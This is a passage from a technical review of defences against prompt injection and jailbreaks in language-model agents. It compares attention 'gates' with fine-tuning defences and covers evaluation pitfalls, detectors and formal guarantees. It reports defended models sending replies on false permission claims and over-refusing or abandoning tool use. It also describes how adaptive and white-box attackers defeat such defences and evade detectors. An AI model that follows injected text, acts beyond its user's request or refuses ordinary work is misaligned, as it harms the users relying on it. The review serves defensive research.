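The main black-box test used RL-Hammer, which trains one language model to attack another. The attacker, a small Llama model, rewrites a malicious goal as an injection and receives a reward when the target carries it out. Shilov and colleagues trained a separate attacker against each version of GPT-OSS-20B, then tried every attacker on every version with 100 new goals from InjecAgent. An attack succeeded if the target's first tool call used the attacker's chosen tool.

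| Attacker trained against | Undefended | SecAlign | Gates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended GPT-OSS-20B | 95% | 27% | 5% |
| SecAlign | 97% | 85% | 10% |
| Gates | 89% | 46% | 3% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 87% | 31% | 2% |

The best attacker reached 97% without a defence, 85% against SecAlign and 10% against the gates. For Llama-3.3-70B, the figures were 99%, 82% and 1%.

The attacker trained against the gates did worse on them than the attacker trained against SecAlign did. It succeeded in only 3.2% of its training attempts, so it had few rewards to learn from, even though the researchers gave it an easier target to practise on. An attacker that trained on weak gates first and then on gradually stronger ones might do better, so 10%, the best result from these attackers, is not an upper limit.

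An attacker with the model's weights was much more successful. The researchers started with a strong published attack and had the AI model GPT-5.6 Sol improve it over 50 rounds against the gated GPT-OSS-20B. The improved attack reached 50% success against the gates, but it took 2.6 to 2.7 times as much computation as the undefended and SecAlign versions required on AgentDojo, and 3.2 to 3.6 times as much on InjecAgent.

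That is a fairly modest obstacle for someone who can run the model privately. With the same compute limit, the original attack succeeded against the gates on only 2% of the InjecAgent examples, so without the tailored version the gates would have looked almost unbreakable on that benchmark.

On Llama-3.3-70B, the gates showed no advantage over SecAlign in the white-box test. The improved attack succeeded on 12 of 20 examples without a defence, 6 with SecAlign and 7 with the gates. Twenty examples are too few to rank the two defences, but these results do not suggest that the threefold advantage extends to the larger model.

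These results also don't show that gates are better than fine-tuning in general, because both defences were trained on simple, fixed injections. *SecPO* (Chen, Peng and colleagues, 2026) fine-tunes on much stronger injections, which another model refines over up to 240 attempts per example. It also uses a different loss, which compares the model in training with the original model's behaviour on the clean prompt, whereas SecAlign's loss uses the original model's insecure behaviour on the injected prompt.

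With Qwen3.6-27B, an adaptive attack allowed 800 attempts per AgentDojo task succeeded on 78.8% of tasks against Meta-SecAlign and 8.8% against SecPO. Nobody seems to have directly compared SecPO with the gates. Training the gates on SecPO's stronger injections would show whether the two improvements work better together than either does alone.

### Knowledge and conversation

The gates barely lowered scores on tests of knowledge. On MMLU-Pro, a hard multiple-choice test, GPT-OSS-20B saw five worked examples before each question and scored 68.3% without a defence, 67.2% with gates, 59.4% with SecAlign and 52.1% with ASIDE. Llama-3.3-70B scored 56.3% without a defence, 54.8% with gates and 16.1% with SecAlign. The SecAlign model often answered one of the examples instead of the final question. Its score rose to 54.0% when each example had its own turn in the conversation, so it had not lost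 the knowledge.

The gates have a built-in advantage in this test because the researchers labelled all of its content as trusted. Every word of the prompt therefore gets the same trusted-text gates, which largely cancel out. Only the gates for template tokens and learned sinks can still change the result.

Conversations with untrusted data are a more demanding test. In three-turn conversations where one turn included such data, the gated Llama followed nearly all of the user's instructions, as the undefended model did. When the data appeared in the second turn, the SecAlign version followed only 43% of the user's instructions in that turn. In one case, the user asked about Thai food and then asked for a recipe for the food named in the data, which was chocolate chip cookies, but the SecAlign version wrote a recipe for pad thai.

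### Tool use

The next table covers agent tasks with GPT-OSS-20B. It includes two learning rates each for SecAlign and the gates, because the learning rate (how much each training step changes the parameters) controls the balance between safety and usefulness.

| Version | AgentDojo: tasks completed under attack | AgentDojo: attack success | AgentDyn: tasks completed under attack | AgentDyn: attack success |
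|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 53.6% | 23.8% | 47.3% | 38.2% |
| SecAlign, lower rate | 56.6% | 2.2% | 53.6% | 13.6% |
| SecAlign, higher rate | 30.8% | 1.3% | 46.8% | 4.6% |
| Gates, lowest rate | 64.6% | 3.4% | 50.2% | 8.9% |
| Gates, highest rate | 59.6% | 1.1% | 38.8% | 0.9% |
| ASIDE | 10.4% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

On AgentDojo, the gates clearly offer the better balance, but they do less well on *AgentDyn* (2026), a benchmark meant mainly to test whether defended agents remain useful. The gates with the highest learning rate, which Shilov and colleagues use for their main results, reduced the share of tasks completed when there was no attack from 58.3% to 41.7%. In Llama-3.3-70B, the gates reduced this share from 33.7% to 18.3%, while SecAlign raised it to 41.7%.

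One likely reason is that AgentDyn's tasks require an agent to change its next step based on what it reads. A gate that weakens an injected command may also weaken a legitimate instruction in a file. The researchers did not test this explanation, but they could by labelling the harmless files in AgentDyn as trusted and checking whether performance recovers.

ASIDE's perfect security scores mean little, because the model had almost stopped using tools. On 79 of 95 AgentDojo tasks without attacks, it obtained no tool output. In one, it generated text saying it was fetching a to-do list but made no tool call.

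The rotation seems to be responsible, because a version with the same kind of training but no rotation completed 64.2% of these tasks, and adding the rotation reduced this to 8.4%. GPT-OSS-20B may be an unfavourable case for ASIDE, since it had already learned to use tools with unrotated text, whereas Zverev and colleagues started from base models with no such training.

### Do the heads need different gates?

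PASTA steers selected attention heads, whereas InstABoost steers all of them. To test whether differences between heads matter, Shilov and colleagues replaced the learned gates in GPT-OSS-20B with the same fixed gate for untrusted text in every head.

On AgentDojo, reducing the weight on untrusted text to about 24% of its normal value relative to other text let the model complete 60.8% of tasks under attack, but 11.1% of attacks succeeded. Reducing it to about 9% lowered attack success to 1.5%, but also lowered task completion to 50.8%. With learned gates, the model completed 59.6% of tasks, and 1.1% of attacks succeeded.

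The learned gates are better, but this may not be because they vary by head, since they also vary with the query token's class and their values were learned in training. A fairer control would train one table of gates and share it among all heads.

Most heads learned to shift attention away from untrusted text. This fits the distraction effect found by Hung and colleagues, in which injected instructions draw the attention of certain heads away from the user's task. A minority of heads learned to shift attention towards untrusted text. Shilov and colleagues suspected that these heads help the model detect injections. To test this, they asked GPT-OSS-20B to summarise emails from LLMail-Inject and flag suspicious content, with the gates switched off in one group of heads at a time.

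| Active gates | Obeyed the injection | Flagged the injection |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.86% | 11.03% |
| Only in heads that shift away from untrusted text | 0.31% | 3.60% |
| Only in heads that shift towards untrusted text | 0.32% | 28.20% |
| All | 0.37% | 3.11% |

The third row supports their suspicion. The last row shows that the complete defence made the model less than a third as likely to flag an injection. This is a drawback because a user whose agent ignores an attack without reporting it may never learn that someone is targeting them.

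The experiment provides much less evidence about which heads stop the model from following injections, because the undefended model followed fewer than one in a hundred. Repeating it on AgentDojo, where injections often succeed without a defence, would be more informative.

### Role confusion

The gates may also help the model track where text came from. In *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) argue that models infer a text's role more from its style than from its official markers. To measure this, they place identical passages of web text inside the markers for different roles, such as user and tool. They train a linear classifier, called a role probe, to recognise the role from the model's internal vectors. Because the words are the same, the probe can learn only the effect of the markers.

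In a real conversation, the probe also responded to style. Text written like a model's reasoning scored 85% as reasoning, even inside user markers. An injection's Userness, the probe's measure of how much it resembled user text, predicted its success. Across 1,000 attempts to make an agent leak data, the success rate rose from 2% in the group with the lowest confusion to 70% in the group with the highest.

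Shilov and colleagues trained such probes on GPT-OSS-20B with and without gates. With gates, the probes recognised tool output far more accurately, and injected text had lower Userness.

This is weak evidence that better role recognition makes the gated model safer. The researchers labelled tool text as untrusted while training the probes on the gated model, and the gates process untrusted tokens differently, so the probes may be detecting the effects of that label. To test whether role recognition matters, a researcher could shift an injection's internal vectors towards the user role with the gates in place and see whether the attack succeeds again.

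### Where the trust boundary fails

The gates depend on correct labels, which someone outside the model has to supply. Labelling is simple when all tool output is untrusted, but real pages can mix trusted and untrusted text. For WASP, a test of web-browsing agents, Shilov and colleagues labelled fixed parts of the interface, such as buttons, as trusted. They labelled posts, issue titles and web addresses as untrusted. If a developer mislabels a hostile post as trusted, the gates treat it like the user's own words. The same happens when a user pastes a hostile email into a message, unless the software marks the pasted text as untrusted.

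Other tasks require the agent to follow instructions in outside text, such as the steps for installing a program. Agents also load skill files, which contain instructions for particular kinds of work. *Skill-Inject* (2026) includes 41 injections for these files, and the injections can be harmful or legitimate depending on the context. Labelling the whole file untrusted makes it less useful, but labelling it trusted lets the injection through.

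An attack need not contain an instruction. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian (2026), in *AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections*, give the example of an email in which someone requests a travel refund and says the department head has approved it. The agent has to read that claim to do its job, and the harm depends on whether the claim is true. They argue informally that no fixed policy can stop every false claim of this kind without also blocking some true ones.

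Their experiments suggest that training against injections can even make such mistakes more common. When the user had asked only for a summary and an email falsely claimed that the assistant had permission to reply, Llama-3.3-70B sent a reply 54.0% of the time, while the SecAlign version sent one 88.2% of the time. Gates have not been tested this way, but reducing attention to the email would weaken the influence of both true and false approvals.

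The gates do not cover jailbreaks typed by the user. The harmful request and any adversarial suffix are both treated as trusted, so they get the same gate, and the balance of attention between them is unchanged for a given query. Labelling the suffix as untrusted would require the software to know already where the attack began.

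## Testing whether an attention-level defence works

In one white-box test, a strong published attack got past attention gates 2% of the time, but a version tailored to the gates succeeded at least half the time. A low attack success rate is therefore weak evidence that a defence works. A sound evaluation checks whether the defence acts through the path its designers claim, withstands attackers who know about it, stops unfamiliar attacks and leaves ordinary answers intact. Checking the path comes first because an edit that simply damages the model can also make attacks fail.

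### Does the edit act through the claimed path?

Researchers often find safety heads by scoring every head in a model, so some heads score highly by luck. Suppose that ablating any one of 1,024 heads has no real effect on refusal, but the measured effect varies by chance with a standard deviation of 3 percentage points. The highest score will typically be about 10 points, but that head's expected effect on new prompts will be zero. To avoid this error, researchers should choose heads on one set of prompts and test them on another, without putting rewordings of the same request in both sets.

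A second check is to zero random heads for comparison. Deng and colleagues zeroed three safety heads in Llama-2-7B and compared the resulting attack success rate with the average from zeroing three random groups of heads.

| Test set | No heads zeroed | Three safety heads zeroed | Three random heads zeroed |
|---|---|---|---|
| AdvBench | 16.0% | 34.0% | 15.6% |
| JailbreakBench | 26.0% | 38.0% | 25.0% |
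| MaliciousInstruct | 58.0% | 75.0% | 58.0% |

The gap is large here, but three random groups would be too few to confirm a smaller one. Chosen heads that were no better than random would still beat all three groups a quarter of the time. With 19 groups, they would do so only one time in 20. The random heads should also come from the same layers as the chosen ones.

A control edit needs to be as strong as the defence. Srivastava and Panda compared edits of unequal strength, because they zeroed at most 20 heads but redirected every head in three layers. Shilov and colleagues came closer by comparing their learned gates with a uniform reduction in attention to untrusted text at several strengths. On AgentDyn, at settings where the model completed about 50% of tasks under attack with either method, 24.3% of attacks succeeded against the uniform reduction and 8.9% against the learned gates. The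 strongest uniform reduction cut attack success below 0.4%, but the model then completed only 2.7% of tasks.

Results are also more convincing if they hold under more than one kind of ablation. *Breaking Refusal in the First Half* (2026) shows how a single method can mislead. Zeroing each of 336 heads in a small Qwen model had no effect on refusal, which could have meant that the ablation code wasn't running. Removing a whole attention layer, as a check, also left refusal at 100%. Removing layers cumulatively from the start of the model cut measured refusal to zero, but the model was writing gibberish instead of complying. Researchers can catch such errors by confirming that the edit changes the model's activations, running an ablation that should certainly have an effect, and reading the model's answers.

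A trained defence could be tested the way suggested for AttentionSwitch, by holding the attention weights at their undefended values. This would show more directly whether the protection depends on restored attention.

### Do the same heads appear again?

A head that matters in one model may have no counterpart in another, even if both have the same design and training data. In *Quantifying LLM Attention-Head Stability*, Bali, Stanley and colleagues (2026) trained 26 kinds of small language model repeatedly from different random starting points. They matched each head to the head with the most similar attention pattern in the same layer of another run. In one eight-layer model, the average similarity was 1.0 in layer 1 but about 0.70 in layer 5.

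Middle layers were generally the least stable. Longer prompts made the mismatch worse, even though the longest had only 50 tokens. Adding weight decay, which shrinks a model's weights slightly during training, made the heads more stable. The largest model had 124 million parameters, so these results may not hold for refusal heads in large chat models.

A defence for one fixed model can rely on attention heads that have no counterpart in other models. Its developer would still have to search for the relevant heads again after retraining the model, and a claim that refusal generally depends on certain heads would need evidence from several training runs.

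The search can also produce different results on the same model. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, found that small changes in the data or search settings produced very different circuits, and they recommend reporting stability routinely. *Certified Circuits* (2026) offers a partial remedy, which is to repeat the search with random variations and keep only the components selected often enough. On 100 classes of images, circuits from different runs overlapped by 97.3% on average. The method guarantees that the selection is stable, but not that the selected components cause the behaviour, and the experiment used image models rather than language models.

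### Does the defence survive an adaptive attack?

An adaptive attack targets a particular defence, using knowledge of it or feedback from it. *A Critical Evaluation of Defenses against Prompt Injection Attacks* (Jia, Shao and colleagues, 2025) argues that researchers should test every defence against both existing and adaptive attacks, with varied user tasks and injected tasks. Two earlier defences, StruQ and SecAlign, had been judged mainly on whether they resisted a single injected sentence.

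Attention Tracker, the detector that monitors attention to the user's instruction, had an AUROC of 1.00 on both benchmarks, but it missed 69% of existing attacks on the one with multiple-choice questions. AUROC measures only whether attacks score lower than harmless inputs. If every harmless input scores 0.9 and every attack scores 0.6, the AUROC is 1.00, but a detector that flags scores below 0.5 misses every attack. An evaluation should therefore report misses and false alarms at a threshold chosen in advance.

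Adaptive attacks did much better. Attention Tracker missed 66% of them on the benchmark of ordinary language tasks and 100% on the multiple-choice benchmark. When the attacker could also change the wording of the injected instruction, the miss rate on ordinary language tasks rose to 96%. The samples were small, at 50 and 25 attacks respectively, but missing all 25 still implies a true miss rate of at least 86%, with 95% confidence.

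Adapting an attack doesn't always improve it. On the language tasks, adapting an automated attack nearly doubled its score against SecAlign, from 0.24 to 0.46 out of 1, but adapting a handwritten attack lowered its score from 0.06 to 0.04. A defence should therefore be judged by its result against the best attack of any kind. White-box attackers have also broken fine-tuned defences by using information about the model's attention.

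*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) provides the broadest evidence. It tested 12 defences against jailbreaks and prompt injections, which worked by changing the prompt, retraining the model, filtering inputs or running a hidden check. The attack success rates originally reported for most of these defences were near zero, but adaptive attacks succeeded against most of them more than 90% of the time. On AgentDojo, for example, success against Meta-SecAlign rose from 2% with fixed attacks to 96% with adaptive ones.

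Attackers did better when they knew how a defence worked, but they didn't always need to know. MELON is a defence that runs the model twice to look for injected commands. An automated search succeeded against it 76% of the time without information about how it works, and 95% of the time with that information. Nasr and colleagues also organised a competition with more than 500 human participants. On a selected set of cases, at least one participant succeeded in every case, while the automated search succeeded in 69%. This compares the combined efforts of many people with one search, so it doesn't show that a typical person is the better attacker.

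None of the 12 defences edits attention, so these results are only indirect evidence about attention-level defences. They are still a good reason to distrust the low attack success rates for Hijacking Suppression and DETAM, which their designers tested only against non-adaptive attacks.

### When an adaptive attack fails to learn

An adaptive attack may fail because the attacker had too little feedback, even if effective prompts exist. For example, an attacking model might learn by comparing eight attempts at the same goal. If the attempts all fail or all succeed, the comparison doesn't show which wording was better.

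In Shilov and colleagues' experiment, the attacker trained against SecAlign succeeded in 80.2% of its training attempts, while the one trained against the gates succeeded in 3.2%. If attempts were independent, about 83% of the first attacker's groups of eight and 23% of the second's would contain both successes and failures. An attacker that started with a success rate of 0.1% would get useful feedback from fewer than 1% of groups and might never improve.

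Evaluators should also try attacks developed against other models, and begin training an attacker against a weakened version of the defence. Reporting the attacker's success during training would help readers tell a strong defence from an attacker that failed to learn.

### Does it cover unseen attacks?

A defence can withstand adaptive versions of one attack and still fail against a different kind. *MECHAUDIT-40* (Guo, Shi and colleagues, 2026) tested a detector called MechAudit on 40 attack mechanisms in eight categories, including adversarial suffixes, ciphers, long conversations, prompt injections and backdoors. The detector reads the residual stream at the last prompt token across all layers, not the attention weights.

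For each test, the researchers removed one mechanism from the detector's training data. On five open models with 3 to 20 billion parameters, MechAudit detected 81.1% of attacks from the missing mechanisms and wrongly flagged 0.70% of harmless inputs. When they removed the mechanism's whole category, MechAudit still detected 78.1% of attacks. This is a harder test than removing one attack and leaving four similar ones in the training data.

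A detector can have a high average detection rate and still miss nearly all attacks that use one mechanism. A simpler detector that also read all layers caught 90.7% of attacks on average, but only 0.5% of those using the mechanism it detected least often. An attacker could choose that mechanism. MechAudit caught at least 50.4% of attacks from every mechanism, averaged over the five models.

The detector needs harmless examples from each model it monitors. When Guo and colleagues skipped this calibration for a model and also removed an attack category from training, the detector caught only 5.0% of attacks. They did not test adaptive attackers, so the 81.1% figure applies only to attackers who do not try to evade MechAudit.

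An alert indicates that the model was exposed to an attack, not that the attack caused harm. For a given model and attack mechanism, the internal signals separated successful attacks from failed ones with an AUROC of only 0.512, barely better than chance. Pooling all the attacks raised the AUROC to 0.656, because some mechanisms succeed more often than others and the signals partly reveal which mechanism is present. A detector can therefore appear to predict success when it has only recognised the type of attack. The same problem could affect studies that find stronger attention signals in successful prompt injections.

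When attacks are rare, most of a detector's alerts can be false even if its false alarm rate is low. If a service received a million prompts, 1,000 of them attacks, MechAudit's average rates would give 811 correct alerts and about 7,000 false ones, so only about one alert in ten would be correct.

Defences that change a model's behaviour need the same kind of test. Obidov and colleagues tested AttentionSwitch on nine kinds of harmful prompt, six of which were absent from its training data. Leaving whole families of related attacks out of training and then testing on them would show more clearly how far its protection extends.

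### What does the defence cost?

A model that refuses everything resists every jailbreak, so an evaluation needs ordinary tasks as well as attacks. In the AttentionSwitch study, one fine-tuned version of OpenChat-3.5 rejected 99.95% of attacks but answered only 1.2% of ordinary prompts. The evaluation should also include harmless prompts with alarming wording, which reveal wrongful refusals. Tests of prompt-injection defences need tasks in which the model must use untrusted text.

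The measured loss of quality also depends on which model the defended one is compared with. The original studies of StruQ and SecAlign compared the defended models' answers with those of a much older model and found little loss. When Jia and colleagues compared defended versions of Llama-3-8B with the undefended model, a judge preferred StruQ's answers 21.6% of the time and SecAlign's 36.4%. On the multiple-choice benchmark, accuracy fell from 45% to 35% with StruQ and 34% with SecAlign.

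Small samples make both costs and benefits uncertain. If 2 of 200 attacks succeed, the observed rate is 1%, but the 95% interval runs from 0.1% to 3.6%. The upper limit $p$ is the rate at which two or fewer successes would occur only 2.5% of the time:

$$\sum_{k=0}^{2} \binom{200}{k} p^k (1-p)^{200-k} = 0.025$$

This gives $p \approx 0.036$. The lower limit, about 0.0012, is the rate at which two or more successes would occur 2.5% of the time. In 10,000 similar attacks, an operator might therefore expect between 12 and 357 successes. Even a true rate of 1% offers little protection against someone who can keep trying, since 100 independent attempts would have a 63% chance of at least one success.

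Rerunning an attack on the same prompts doesn't remove the uncertainty that comes from testing a small set of goals. Shilov and colleagues ran their best black-box attack on the gated GPT-OSS-20B five times with the same 100 goals. It succeeded 10.0% of the time, with a standard error of 0.6 points. That error measures variation between runs, not between goals. Ten successes on 100 different goals give a 95% interval of about 5% to 18%.

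These intervals also assume that future attacks resemble the tested ones. They cannot account for an attacker who finds a better method.

### An invented evaluation

The numbers in this example are invented. A team claims to stop adversarial suffixes by increasing attention to the harmful request in 12 heads. It uses 300 prompts to choose the heads, then tests the defence on 200 different prompts, all of which succeed as attacks when there is no defence.

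| Version | Successful attacks out of 200 |
|---|---|
| No defence | 200 |
| More attention to the request in the chosen heads | 2 |
| Same increase in 12 random heads from the same layers | 110 |
| Same increase towards other prompt text in the chosen heads | 184 |

The defence blocks 198 attacks. It blocks 90 when applied to random heads, so nearly half of the protection doesn't depend on which heads the team chose. When it increases attention to other text instead of the request, it blocks only 16, which supports the claim that attention to the request matters. The team reads the answers to the 198 blocked attacks and finds that 190 are clear refusals and 8 are gibberish.

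An adaptive attack succeeds on 4 of 100 new requests, but its success rate during training was only 1%. The team trains another attacker on a weak version of the defence, then gradually restores the defence to full strength. This attacker succeeds on 48 of 100 requests, with a 95% interval of 38% to 58%.

On attacks not used during its development, the defence cuts the success rate of role-play attacks from 40% to 12%, but that of cipher attacks only from 35% to 34%. On 250 harmless prompts with alarming wording, wrongful refusals rise from 20 to 45. Accuracy on a knowledge test falls from 68% to 67%.

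The team's defence blocks 99% of existing suffix attacks, but about half of adaptive attacks succeed, cipher attacks still work and wrongful refusals have more than doubled. The team could truthfully advertise the 99% figure, but the other results are more useful to an operator facing informed attackers.

### Formal guarantees

Testing covers only a finite set of attacks. Mathematical guarantees avoid this limitation, but existing ones cover much narrower claims than resistance to jailbreaks. Ataei (2026), in *Conic Certification of Transformer Attention*, calculates an upper bound on how far small input changes can move one attention head's output in a chosen direction. Halving the size of the changes reduces the bound's possible overestimate of the true maximum to about a quarter.

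Ataei tested the method on every head of GPT-2 small, and its bounds were typically 4 to 20 times tighter than those from a standard method. When the query can vary, finding the exact maximum is NP-hard even with two tokens, so no known method can solve every case efficiently. The exact maximum is practical to compute if the query is fixed or the attacker can choose only from a list of token substitutions. These results don't bound what a whole chat model will do when an attacker adds a suffix.

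Blocking attention completely gives a stronger guarantee. In *What the Model Cannot See*, Russinovich (2026) prevents every token outside a marked passage from attending to it. Replacing the passage with any other text of the same length then leaves every activation outside it exactly the same. Tests on ten models confirmed this, though models that also move information through channels other than attention needed extra steps. The passage's length can still affect the result, and the model can no longer use the passage to answer questions.

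*Can AI Keep a Secret?* (2025) proposes a similar rule based on trust, which stops less trusted tokens from influencing computations at more trusted positions. But an assistant that summarises a web page has to let the page influence its answer. *On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models* (2026) proves that if the positions that determine a model's actions give any attention to untrusted text, that text enters the computation. A useful assistant therefore can't keep untrusted text completely separate, but a small amount of attention need not be enough for an attack to succeed.

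Other guarantees don't depend on attention weights. *GIF* (2026) gives an upper bound on how much information flows from a passage to the model's output. The proof is computer-checked, but it relies on assumptions about how the model behaves near the given prompt. *GIF* tracked these flows better than attention-based methods did. However, a large flow isn't necessarily harmful, since a good summary also depends heavily on the page it summarises.

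*Provable Defense Framework for LLM Jailbreaks via Noise-Augumented Alignment* (2026) instead classifies many random samples of a prompt's tokens and combines the results. If an attacker changes 5 of 100 tokens and each sample contains 20 tokens, about 32% of samples contain none of the changed ones. The guarantee covers only a limited number of changes, so it would not hold against an attacker who rewrites the whole prompt.

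### Tests on closed frontier models

Outside tests of closed models measure only behaviour, and the two described here used models that are now old. Jia and colleagues attacked GPT-4o-mini, which OpenAI had trained to give priority to more trusted instructions. An existing handwritten injection scored 0.68 and 0.75 out of 1 on their two benchmarks. Nasr and colleagues succeeded more than 90% of the time against Gemini 2.5 Pro protected by Google's Model Armor filter.

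A newer test shows the same gap between fixed and adaptive attacks. Shilov and colleagues found that fixed injections never succeeded against GPT-5.6 Luna on 100 goals, while an attacker trained against it succeeded 36% of the time. The adaptive attack succeeded only 10% of the time against the gated GPT-OSS-20B, but the two models differ in much more than their attention, so this doesn't show that gates would help Luna.

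MechAudit's tests excluded closed models, and no one appears to have published a test of an attention-level defence on a closed frontier model. The companies that run these models could do such tests themselves or give outside researchers enough access to do them.
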